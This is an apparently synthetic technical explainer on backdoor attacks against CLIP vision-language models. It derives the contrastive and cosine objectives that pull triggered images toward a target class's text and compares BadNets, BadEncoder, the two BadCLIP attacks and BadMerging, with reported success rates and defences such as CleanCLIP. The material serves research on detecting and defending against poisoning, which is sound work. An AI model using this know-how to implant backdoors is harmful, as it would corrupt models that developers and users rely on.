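# Backdoors that align trigger images with a target class's text in vision-language models, and their effect on clean performance

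## How CLIP compares images with text, and what a backdoor is

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of vision-language models that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model converts an image and a text into vectors and measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Developers use it to sort pictures into categories, to find images that match a sentence, and as a component of larger systems. CLIP models learn from captioned pictures collected from the internet. The original version used 400 million, and nobody looks through a collection that large by hand.

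A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker implants in a model during training. A particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, activates it. A backdoored CLIP model labels ordinary photographs about as well as a clean one, but it assigns almost any photograph containing the trigger to one class that the attacker chose in advance. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. The attacks exploit this by training the model on doctored examples, which moves any image containing the trigger close to the text that names the attacker's class.

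### Two encoders, one space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two neural networks. The image encoder is either a ResNet (a convolutional network) or a Vision Transformer, and the text encoder is a Transformer like those in language models. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into the same space, so images and sentences both become vectors with the same number of coordinates. CLIP then scales each vector to length one to produce the embedding of the image or text.

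Write $u$ for the embedding of an image $x$ and $v$ for the embedding of a text $t$. Their similarity is the dot product

$$s(x,t) = u \cdot v,$$

and because both vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$. The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every text, which gives an $N \times N$ grid. Only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to pairs that really occurred together. The contrastive loss pushes those entries up relative to the rest:

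$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ with text $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the similarity of an image with its own caption, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The loss is symmetric because it averages the two tasks. In a batch of 32,768, a model that gave every option equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

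Only differences between similarities matter, because a constant added to every similarity in the grid cancels out of both fractions. A caption need not be very similar to its image, as long as it is more similar than the other captions are. This leaves room for a modality gap, a separation between the regions that image and text embeddings occupy.

The temperature decides how much a small difference counts. The quantity in the exponent, $s/\tau$, is a logit. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but they did not let the multiplier $1/\tau$ rise above 100, because training became unstable beyond that. So $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01, and in trained CLIP models it sits at about that value. A similarity difference of 0.1 then becomes a logit difference of 10, and the model considers the closer text about 22,000 times as probable as the other. Even a difference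 of 0.01 makes it 2.7 times as probable. (The notation varies. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, a method for removing backdoors from CLIP, write $\tau$ for the multiplier itself.)

### Classifying with sentences

A conventional image classifier has a fixed list of classes built into its last layer. CLIP has none, and the user supplies the list after training. For each class the user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a banana", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding. CLIP then chooses the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. This is zero-shot classification: the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. If $t_c$ is the prompt for class $c$, the probability of that class is

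$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(x,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s(x,t_k)/\tau}},$$

where $k$ runs over all the classes on the list.

The wording of the text has a small effect on accuracy. A class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the label alone, and that averaging the text embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

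Suppose a photograph of a dog has similarity 0.27 with "a photo of a dog", 0.22 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.15 with "a photo of a banana". At a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 27, 22 and 15, and CLIP gives "dog" a probability of about 99%. The margin of a text is the image's similarity with it minus the image's highest similarity with any other text. The margin is 0.05 for "dog" and −0.12 for "banana". Any change that raises the margin for "banana" above zero changes the label to "banana", whether it moves the image closer to that text, further from the other texts, or both.

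The other common way to use CLIP is to train a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, on the image embeddings of labelled examples while keeping the image encoder frozen. The probe doesn't use the text encoder, so an attack that targets a class's text embedding won't necessarily fool it.

### The vocabulary of backdoors

The attacker picks a target class, say banana, and target text, the captions or prompts that name it. The trigger may be a small visible patch or a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and an image with the trigger added is called a triggered image. A poisoned pair is a triggered image placed in the training data with a caption that names the target class. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023), which proposes another defence, describes the typical case, in which the attacker takes an arbitrary captioned image, adds the trigger, and replaces the caption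 with "a photo of a banana". The caption is usually false, but it can be true. In what the paper calls a label-consistent attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images whose captions already mention bananas.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Antidote*, write the attacker's aim as two conditions on the same model. In the case of an image trigger alone, with $\hat{x}$ for the triggered version of image $x$, they come to

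$$\arg\max_c\, s(x,t_c) = \text{the true class}, \qquad \arg\max_c\, s(\hat{x},t_c) = \text{the target class}.$$

The basic attack does this with the ordinary CLIP loss. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) formalises the poisoned training run as minimising that loss on the clean pairs plus the same loss on the poisoned pairs, so nothing in the training procedure distinguishes false captions from true ones.

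Clean accuracy (CA) is accuracy on images without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Wang and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, because labeling them correctly is not a success for the attacker. On ImageNet, that is one class in a thousand, so including them could change ASR by about 0.1 percentage points at most. A larger source of confusion is that ASR is also used for tasks other than classification, where success is defined differently. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) test caption retrieval and count an attack as successful if text related to the target appears among the ten best matches, which is easier than ranking first.

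Backdoors and adversarial examples both involve an altered image and a wrong label, but only a backdoor requires the attacker to change the model. A backdoor's trigger works because the model learned to respond to it during training. To make an adversarial example, the attacker searches for a change to the image that an existing model gets wrong. The two attacks can interact. In a backdoored CLIP model, Sun and colleagues found that most of the adversarial examples they made were more similar to the target text than to their original text, even though the examples' image embeddings stayed well apart from those of triggered images.

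Data poisoning is the broader term for tampering with training data, and much of it involves no trigger. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse overall, which lowers its clean accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model mislabel one particular image, chosen beforehand, without changing how it labels other images. A backdoor can affect more images, because the attacker can add the trigger to ones that did not exist when the model was trained.

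### Who the attacker is

Some attackers can only contribute data to a model that someone else trains. They post captioned images where a web crawler will find them, or slip them into a dataset that others download. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises this case. In its setup, the attacker replaces a small part of a clean dataset with poisoned pairs, and a victim who does not know which pairs are poisoned trains CLIP on the whole dataset. The attacker does not control the loss, the length of training, or what the victim later does with the model.

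Other attackers train the model themselves and publish it. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an adversary who starts from a clean CLIP model with full access to its parameters, fine-tunes it on partly poisoned data, and releases the result. This attacker can use the model to shape the trigger, which someone who contributes images without access to the model cannot do. The paper notes that the attack could also be released as a poisoned dataset, because it doesn't change the standard CLIP training procedure. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) considers a narrower case, in which an outside contractor tunes only the prompts and leaves both encoders unchanged, so the backdoor is in the text embeddings.

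A defender who trains on a suspect dataset can inspect the image-text pairs and remove some of them, but one who downloads a finished model may have only the weights and whatever clean images are available.

### The first demonstration, in 2021

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on models that learn from images and text together. They considered an attacker who contributes training data. They estimated that this attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's training set to match the poisoning rates that earlier attacks on supervised classifiers needed, which is not realistic. So they studied how effective an attack could be with far fewer altered images.

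Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder from scratch on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of about 3 million captioned web images. With 300 poisoned pairs, 0.01% of the data, the backdoor's attack success rate against zero-shot classification reached about 50%. Targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger, needed only three poisoned pairs to make the model mislabel a chosen image 40% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy. However, the embeddings of two triggered images had a similarity of 0.78, compared with a typical similarity of about 0.1 for two unrelated clean images.

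Two of Carlini and Terzis's findings bear on larger models. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million, which suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their percentage. With only 75, however, the attack weakened once the dataset grew past a million pairs. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor than small ones. The experiments stopped at 3 million pairs and about 30 million parameters, so we can only guess whether either trend holds for a training set of 400 million pairs. They also found, but could not explain, that a backdoor could succeed against zero-shot classification and fail against a linear probe on the same model.

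Bansal and colleagues exceeded the 50% figure in 2023, when they repeated the experiment, again training from scratch on CC3M. Their attack success rate was 95% with 75 poisoned pairs and 98% with 300. The two studies used different training schedules and different poisoned captions, with the later captions modelled on classification prompts. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

### The set-up that later studies share

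Models trained from scratch on CC3M are weak. Those of Bansal and colleagues classified only about 19% of ImageNet images correctly, so in the same paper they also poisoned a strong model, OpenAI's own CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which scores 59.6% on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, of which 1,500, or 0.3%, were poisoned with banana as the target class. The fine-tuned model had a clean accuracy of 58.4% and an attack success rate of 94.6%.

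This became the usual test setup. Liang and colleagues adopted it, as did Kong and colleagues. Sun and colleagues kept the numbers but changed the target class to mushroom. Wang and colleagues still used it in November 2026, adding a Vision Transformer alongside the ResNet. Chen and colleagues use a similar setup, with a ResNet-50 and CC3M but a poisoning rate of 0.5%. All of them test on ImageNet.

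Five of these studies include a plain visible patch as the trigger, so we can compare them to see how repeatable the results are. Researchers call this attack BadNets, after a 2017 attack on ordinary classifiers. The following results are for the ResNet-50 model before any defence.

| Study | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | 58.7 | 96.3 |
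| Kong and colleagues | 58.8 | 96.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 58.9 | 99.5 |

Papers testing nominally the same attack report clean accuracies within a point of each other, but their attack success rates vary by almost 12 points. The experiments differ in some details; for example, Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned for 5 passes through the data and Wang and colleagues for 10. A gap of a few points in attack success between two papers therefore means little, and comparisons within one paper are much safer.

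The set-up also favours the attacker. The poisoning rate of 0.3% is thirty times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis got their 50%, and the poisoned pairs are added in a short round of fine-tuning after the original training. These conditions fit an attacker who publishes a doctored model, or a victim who fine-tunes on a bad dataset. They are a poor guide to what someone could achieve by scattering 1,500 images among the 400 million of an original training run.

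## How the objective pulls triggered images toward the target text

To implant a backdoor in CLIP, an attacker has to raise the similarity between triggered images and the target text, using a training goal called an alignment objective. The attacker must also preserve clean behaviour, usually with the ordinary loss on clean pairs.

The attacks in this section use text as the target because CLIP's zero-shot labels depend on it, but a backdoor can use other targets. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of CLIP backdoors, covers an older attack called BadEncoder, which moves triggered inputs toward target representations the attacker chooses.

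### How much similarity the attack needs

For example, a classifier might have two classes, dog and banana, and receive a photograph of a dog. The similarities below are made up but realistic in size, and the temperature is 0.01.

| Image | Similarity with "dog" | Similarity with "banana" | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.005% |
| Dog photo with trigger | 0.24 | 0.27 | 95% |

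The trigger raises the margin for "banana" from −0.10 to 0.03. A margin of 0.03 is a logit difference of 3, which gives "banana" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or about 0.95, against "dog". Most of the change comes from the image moving toward "banana" (0.09), and the rest from it moving away from "dog" (0.04).

A triggered image with a similarity of 0.27 would not stand out among correctly matched images and texts. The clean photo's similarity to its own correct text was only slightly higher. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), a paper on backdoors in image generators, used a clean CLIP model to compare generated images with the 35 prompts they were supposed to depict, and found a mean similarity of 0.30, plus or minus 0.03.

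With more classes, the target text can have the highest probability even when that probability is low. Suppose the list had 1,000 classes and the triggered image had a similarity of 0.24 with each of the 999 texts other than the one for "banana". The probability of "banana" would be only about 2%, but that would still be the highest, so CLIP would label the image "banana" and the attack would count as a success.

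Some descriptions of these attacks make the goal sound more demanding. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write that the triggered image should be much more similar to the target caption than the clean image is. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the triggered image's similarity with the target caption should be much greater than the clean image's similarity with its own caption. In the example, 0.27 is well above the clean photo's 0.18 with "banana" but below its 0.28 with "dog", and the attack still works. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made their own backdoored models by ordinary contrastive fine-tuning, which doesn't enforce either inequality.

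### Three forms of the objective

Here, $\hat{x}$ is a triggered image and $t^*$ is the target text. The alignment objective has three forms, which differ in what they compare the target text with.

The implicit form is the ordinary contrastive loss applied to poisoned pairs. For one poisoned pair, the half of the loss that picks a caption for the image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{implicit}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(\hat{x},t^*)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(\hat{x},t_j)/\tau}},$$

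where $j$ runs over all the captions in the batch, including $t^*$. Because it adds no new term to the loss, it is the only form available to an attacker who contributes data and has no control over training.

The explicit contrastive form has the same fraction, but the texts in the denominator are the prompts for a list of classes. It is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the target class as the label. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses this loss to attack model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several fine-tuned models. The attacker trains one of those models with the usual classification loss on clean images plus this loss on triggered ones, then contributes it to the merge.

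The explicit cosine form drops the comparison altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = 1 - s(\hat{x},t^*).$$

BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues' 2026 successor to BadCLIP, adds it to the contrastive loss. The text in the formula is the poisoned pair's caption, which in BadCLIP++ is the original description with a phrase about the target class inserted. The term therefore pulls the image partly toward a description of what it really shows. Such captions make alignment harder. When Liang and colleagues used them in the original BadCLIP and changed nothing else, the attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 63.2%.

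### What moves

Training can raise the similarity between an image and a caption by moving the image embedding, the text embedding or both. In the implicit form, both encoders can change, and the attacker cannot choose between them. Carlini and Terzis considered this the main difficulty in poisoning CLIP compared with an ordinary classifier. The text encoder could move the target captions toward the triggered images, while the image encoder, which they wanted to corrupt, could stay the same. They therefore gave the poisoned images many different captions about the target class. The model could still learn to shift every one of those captions, but shifting the images is simpler.

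Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the text encoder, which is common practice when fine-tuning CLIP for one task. The class text embeddings then stay fixed, so training can only move the image embeddings. The cosine term that BadCLIP++ adds during training can change both encoders.

The attacker can also freeze the whole model and use the same losses to optimise the trigger's pixels. Zhang and colleagues do this with cross-entropy over class texts before they train the encoder. BadCLIP++ does it with the negative cosine, which differs from $\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$ only by a constant and so has the same gradient. Liang and colleagues describe that term as retained from BadCLIP, but the formula in the BadCLIP paper is contrastive, because it compares the target text with the other captions in the batch.

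Bai and colleagues (2023), in a separate paper also called *BadCLIP*, train the trigger together with a small network that generates part of the prompt for each image. The trigger therefore changes the text embeddings as well as the image embedding.

### The gradient of the contrastive loss

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image embedding gives the direction and strength of the pull in a training step. Let $u$ be the embedding of a triggered image, $v_*$ the embedding of its target caption, and $v_j$ the embeddings of the other captions in the batch. Write $s_* = u\cdot v_*$ and $s_j = u\cdot v_j$ for the similarities, and $p_*$ and $p_j$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to those captions. The loss for this image is

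$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_* = -\frac{s_*}{\tau} + \log\Big(e^{s_*/\tau} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).$$

Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_*} = -\frac{1-p_*}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau}.$$

*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) gives the same derivatives and notes that the pull on the matched pair equals in size the combined push on the mismatched pairs. The two are equal because the probabilities of the other captions sum to $1-p_*$.

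Each similarity is a dot product with $u$, so its gradient with respect to $u$ is simply the text embedding. Training moves against the gradient, in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = \frac{1-p_*}{\tau}\Big(v_* - \sum_{j} q_j v_j\Big), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_*}.$$

*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) writes the gradient in this form, which separates direction from strength. The bracket gives the direction, which is toward the target caption and away from a weighted average of the others. The weights $q_j$ add up to one and are larger for captions more similar to the image. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption that is 0.03 more similar than another has about 20 times its weight. The factor in front, $(1-p_*)/\tau$, gives the strength and approaches zero as $p_*$ approaches one.

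CLIP scales embeddings to length one, which cancels any part of this pull that would lengthen or shorten the vector, so only the part that turns $u$ has an effect. The chain rule passes the pull back from the embedding to whatever the attacker can change, whether that is the encoder's weights or the trigger's pixels.

The other half of CLIP's loss trains the model to match each caption to its image. Its gradient has the same structure, with the other images in the batch as negatives, and it also shrinks once the triggered image is clearly the best match for its caption.

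Judging by the formula, the two contrastive forms push triggered images away from different texts. In the explicit form, "dog" is always on the list, so a triggered dog photo is always pushed away from its true class. In the implicit form, the poisoned pair no longer has its true caption, so the batch mentions dogs only if another pair does, and the photo is pushed mostly away from captions about other things. A margin over unrelated texts can still help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know which classes the target would compete with and used random words instead. With enough random words, the target also beat the real classes on triggered images.

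Two poisoned pairs can also appear in the same batch. If their captions are identical, the probability of each image's own caption can't exceed one half, so the loss for each image can't fall below $\ln 2$. Once the other captions have negligible probability, the pull toward one copy of the caption and the push away from the other cancel exactly, so the remaining loss doesn't move the image embeddings.

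### Where the pull stops

To see how quickly the pull fades, suppose that the batch contains $n$ other captions and that the triggered image is equally similar to all of them. If the margin of the target text is $m$, its probability is

$$p_* = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-m/\tau}}.$$

The table uses a batch of 128 pairs ($n = 127$) and a temperature of 0.01. "Pull" means the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the target similarity.

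| Margin | Probability of target text | Contrastive pull | Cosine pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 46 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.99996 | 0.004 | 1 |

The contrastive pull halves as the margin grows from 0 to 0.05, then falls by a factor of 80 between 0.05 and 0.10. After that, every extra 0.01 divides it by about 2.7. The pull never reaches zero, but past a margin of about 0.10 it barely moves the image. Zero-shot classification requires less than this, since any positive margin changes the label. A margin of 0.10 doesn't require an extreme similarity to the target text. If the other captions have a similarity of 0.15 to the image, a target similarity of 0.25 is enough.

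The stopping point depends on the batch size and the temperature. The target text reaches a probability of one half when the margin is $\tau\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of other captions. That is 0.048 for 127 other captions, and 0.104 for the 32,767 in the batches that Radford and colleagues used for the original CLIP. This margin grows only logarithmically with batch size, so temperature matters more. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) works through a similar case, in which the matched pair has similarity $C$ and every mismatched pair has similarity $-C$. At a temperature of 0.25 with 16 options, the gradient was still above zero as $C$ approached 1, its maximum. The early fading in the table results from CLIP's very low temperature.

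With the cosine form, by contrast, the derivative of $1 - s_*$ with respect to $s_*$ is always −1, however similar the embeddings are and however far ahead the target text already is. Because the embedding can only turn, the effective pull is proportional to $\sqrt{1-s_*^2}$, which is 95% of full strength at a similarity of 0.3 and 44% at 0.9. The pull vanishes only at a similarity of 1, when the image and text embeddings coincide, and typical correctly matched image-text pairs are far less similar than that.

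The cosine loss also ignores the other texts, so it doesn't guarantee by itself that the attack works. Suppose training raises the triggered dog photo's similarity with "banana" from 0.18 to 0.27 but also raises its similarity with "dog" from 0.28 to 0.30. The cosine loss has improved, but the model still labels the photo "dog". BadCLIP++ avoids this by keeping the contrastive loss, which does compare texts. While the target text's margin over the other texts is small, the contrastive loss should dominate and determine the label. Once the margin is large enough, the contrastive loss should have little effect, while the cosine loss continues to raise the similarity.

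It follows that the explicit cosine form is the one that should produce excessive similarity, meaning triggered images that are closer to the target text than real pictures of the target class are. Models trained with either contrastive form should mostly stop at a moderate margin. This is a derivation from the formulas and not a measurement, and there are several reasons why a trained model might depart from it:

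- A trigger might raise an image's similarity with every text by the same amount. The contrastive loss ignores such a shift, so a contrastive backdoor could have a high similarity by accident.
- The weight of the cosine term matters. The table gives both losses equal weight, but BadCLIP++ gives the cosine term a far smaller one, and a weak pull may not get far in a short round of fine-tuning.
- Clean pairs hold the model back. If a batch contains a real banana photo with its caption, and a triggered image matches that caption better than the photo does, the contrastive loss pushes the triggered image away. Few batches contain such a pair, because few captions mention any one class. BadCLIP++ also has a penalty on changes to weights that matter for clean images.
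- When the model is frozen and only the trigger changes, the pixels limit the similarity. A small patch can only move an embedding so far.

Attack success rates can't show whether the cosine training term increases the target text's margin over other texts, because they stop rising once the target text is the best match for every triggered image. When Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++, the rate was already 98.9% without the term, and adding it raised the rate to 99.99%. The difference was much larger after CleanCLIP, a defence by Bansal and colleagues that fine-tunes the model on clean image-text pairs. The attack then succeeded 81.1% of the time without the term and 99.98% with it. A larger margin would explain this, since fine-tuning would take longer to remove it, but the term could also have made the backdoor more durable in some other way. Distinguishing these explanations would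 require measuring the similarities themselves.

### BadCLIP's head start

The original BadCLIP applies the contrastive loss twice, first to the trigger and then to the model. Liang and colleagues started from a weakness of fixed triggers, which is that clean CLIP does not associate an arbitrary patch with a target class such as bananas. Training therefore has to build the whole connection by changing the weights, and a large change is easier for a defender to notice and reverse.

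Their reasoning begins with both unknowns at once. Let $\Theta_0$ be the weights of the clean model, $\epsilon$ the change that poisoning makes to them, and $\delta$ the trigger. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{\epsilon}\,\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(\delta,\ \Theta_0 + \epsilon)$$

while keeping $\epsilon$ small, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss on poisoned pairs. In the ideal case $\epsilon$ is zero. The clean model would then already contain what they call a natural backdoor, a pattern that makes it choose the target text without any tampering. So they set $\epsilon$ to zero and look for the trigger that comes closest to this ideal:

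$$\mathcal{L}_t(\delta) = -\sum_i \log\frac{e^{s(\hat{x}_i,\,t^*_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(\hat{x}_i,\,t_j)/\tau}},$$

with every similarity computed by the clean model. The target texts $t^*_i$ are varied natural descriptions of the target class, such as "Bananas on a leaf", and not a single fixed sentence. Only after this step do they train the model on poisoned pairs made with the finished trigger. (BadCLIP's full loss for the trigger has a further term, which moves triggered images toward photographs of real bananas.)

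The gradient derived above explains why a trigger that is already close to the target text should need smaller weight changes. A poisoned pair pulls on the weights in proportion to $1-p_*$. With 127 equally similar rivals, a trigger that starts at a margin of zero exerts almost the full pull. If shaping the trigger has already produced a margin of 0.05, the initial pull is less than half as strong, and at 0.10 it is about 0.6% of full strength. The triggered image also has less distance left to move. The model already nearly fits the poisoned pairs, and the clean pairs cause most of the changes during fine-tuning.

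The head start makes little difference to whether an attack on an undefended model works. In the same paper, BadCLIP's attack success rate was 98.8%, against 96.3% for a fixed patch, so training can evidently build the connection without a head start. Under the rationale, the head start should instead reduce how much the weights change. Liang and colleagues tested this indirectly, by checking whether the backdoor survived detection and further fine-tuning.

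Model merging offers a more direct test, because it scales the weight change down by a known factor. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one backdoored CLIP model with nine clean ones, which left only a tenth of the backdoored model's weight change. They compared a fixed patch with the BadMerging attack, in which Zhang and colleagues optimise the trigger on the clean model, much as BadCLIP does. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the attack success rate was 0.2% for the fixed patch and 27% for BadMerging. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rates were 0.3% and 84%. A small fraction of the weight change was therefore often enough if the trigger was already aligned with the target text, but almost never enough otherwise.

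The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger, because BadMerging also changes how the encoder is trained. It mixes the triggered image's embeddings from the backdoored and original encoders in random proportions, then applies the cross-entropy loss to the mixture. This trains the encoder so that points between the two embeddings also match the target text best, which the attack needs if it is to survive being diluted by merging. However, Pawlak and colleagues also merged only clean models, and there the optimised triggers still had an effect while fixed patches had none.

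That result makes the optimised trigger look like an adversarial example, since it fools a model that nobody has tampered with. It is less clear how effective the trigger is alone. Pawlak and colleagues describe such triggers as effective on the clean model, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that theirs failed as an attack without the backdoored weights. The two papers may differ on how high a success rate counts as effective. Either way, the alignment comes partly from the trigger and partly from the weight change, so a defender who inspects only the weights will miss part of the backdoor.

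## Close to the text is not the same as close to the class's images

A triggered dog photo can match "a photo of a banana" better than it matches any other prompt, even though its embedding is far from those of real banana photos. This matters to anyone who uses CLIP with a linear probe, which classifies image embeddings without using the text encoder.

A short calculation shows how loose the connection is. Let $v_*$ be the embedding of the target text. Any image embedding splits into a part along $v_*$ and a part at right angles to it. Suppose that a triggered image $\hat{u}$ and a real banana photo $b$ both have a similarity of 0.3 with the target text, and write $\hat{w}$ and $w_b$ for the directions of their right-angled parts. The similarity between the two images is then

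$$\hat{u}\cdot b = 0.3^2 + (1-0.3^2)\,\hat{w}\cdot w_b = 0.09 + 0.91\,\hat{w}\cdot w_b.$$

The images' shared closeness to the text contributes only 0.09 to their similarity. The rest depends on directions that the target text does not constrain, so the similarity can be anything from −0.82 to 1. The range is this wide because the modality gap keeps the similarity between matched images and texts at about 0.3. If it were near 1, images close to the same text would also have to be close to each other.

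Attackers have used this freedom in different ways. Two of the attacks below are called BadCLIP, but they come from different research groups and work differently.

| Attack | What triggered images come to match | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain poisoned pairs | Captions naming the target class | The training data, and through it both encoders |
| BadEncoder | A photo of the target class | The image encoder |
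| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | Captions and photos of the target class | The trigger, then both encoders |
| BadCLIP (Bai and colleagues) | A prompt that shifts when the trigger is present | The trigger and a prompt generator |

### Aligning with photographs

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, designed an attack that uses no text at all. The attacker chooses a reference photo of the target class, for example a truck, and fine-tunes a clean image encoder on unlabelled images. Write $f$ for the clean encoder, $f'$ for the altered one and $r$ for the reference photo. Averaged over the images, the loss is

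$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos\big(f'(\hat{x}), f'(r)\big) - \lambda_1\cos\big(f'(r), f(r)\big) - \lambda_2\cos\big(f'(x), f(x)\big),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term moves triggered images onto the reference photo. The second keeps the reference photo where the clean encoder put it, and the third does the same for clean images, which preserves their accuracy.

The attack gives trigger images whatever label the classifier gives the reference photo, so it fails if the classifier mislabels that photo. Jia and colleagues showed this with a small encoder they had trained only on images and a classifier for STL10, a set of photos in ten classes. One truck photo gave an attack success rate of 99.7%. Two other truck photos, which the classifier mislabelled, gave 11.6% and 0.2% when each was used alone. Using all three together gave 99.2%.

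The attack can work on very different classifiers because two images with nearly identical embeddings will usually get the same label, whether the classifier compares them with text (zero-shot) or learned its classes from labelled photos. Jia and colleagues tested both kinds on OpenAI's CLIP, using STL10, a traffic-sign dataset and a dataset of house-number digits. Success rates were 99.3% to 99.99% for classifiers trained on image embeddings and 99.8% to 100% for zero-shot classification.

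The zero-shot result on digits is weak evidence because clean CLIP recognised only 11.7% of the digits, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, and already assigned 54% of triggered images to the target class. STL10 is a better test because clean CLIP classified 94.6% of its images correctly and labelled 10% of triggered images "truck". The attack raised that share to 99.96%.

BadEncoder did worse in later tests. Sun and colleagues measured a zero-shot success rate of 80% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Bai and colleagues found that the attack depends heavily on how many unlabelled images the attacker has. On STL10, its success rate fell from 99.96% with 50,000 such images to 17% with 1,000.

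### Aligning with text and photographs together

Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP aims at captions and photographs at once. Besides the contrastive text term described in the previous section, the loss for shaping the trigger has an image term. In simplified form, for a triggered image $\hat{u}$, its clean original $u$ and a real banana photo $b$, it is

$$\max\big(0,\; d(\hat{u}, b) - d(\hat{u}, u) + \eta\big),$$

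where $d$ is a distance between embeddings and $\eta$ a required gap. The term falls to zero once the triggered image is closer to the banana photo than to its own original by the amount $\eta$. It therefore doesn't require triggered images to coincide with banana photos. It also acts only while the attacker shapes the trigger on a frozen, clean model. The later training on poisoned pairs uses CLIP's ordinary loss, which compares images with captions and never with other images.

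To find out what each term contributes, Liang and colleagues designed triggers with one or both of them and measured zero-shot success on ImageNet.

| Terms used to shape the trigger | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR after CleanCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 98.52 | 74.47 |
| Image only | 97.17 | 65.24 |
| Both | 98.62 | 87.56 |

Without a defence, the three versions are practically equal, because each trigger makes "banana" the best-matching text. After the CleanCLIP defence, the two terms together do better than either alone.

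In the "image only" row, the attacker left the text term out when designing the trigger, but the poisoned pairs still had captions about bananas. Training on those pairs still aligned triggered images with the target text, so the ablation does not show that closeness to banana photos is enough without text alignment.

### Moving the prompt to meet the image

Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP leaves both encoders exactly as OpenAI released them. It attacks prompt learning, a cheap way of adapting CLIP to a task in which the developer replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class. In this attack, a small network generates those vectors afresh for each image, from the image's embedding. The class texts are therefore no longer fixed. CLIP chooses

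$$\arg\max_c\; u(x)\cdot v_c(x),$$

where $v_c(x)$ is the text embedding of class $c$ as generated for image $x$. The trigger is a faint noise pattern, which moves the image embedding and the target class's text embedding close together.

To separate the trigger's effect on the image encoder from its effect on the prompt generator, Bai and colleagues independently gave each one either the clean or the triggered image. They measured the similarity between the image and the target prompt in all four combinations. Average similarity was highest when both received the triggered image.

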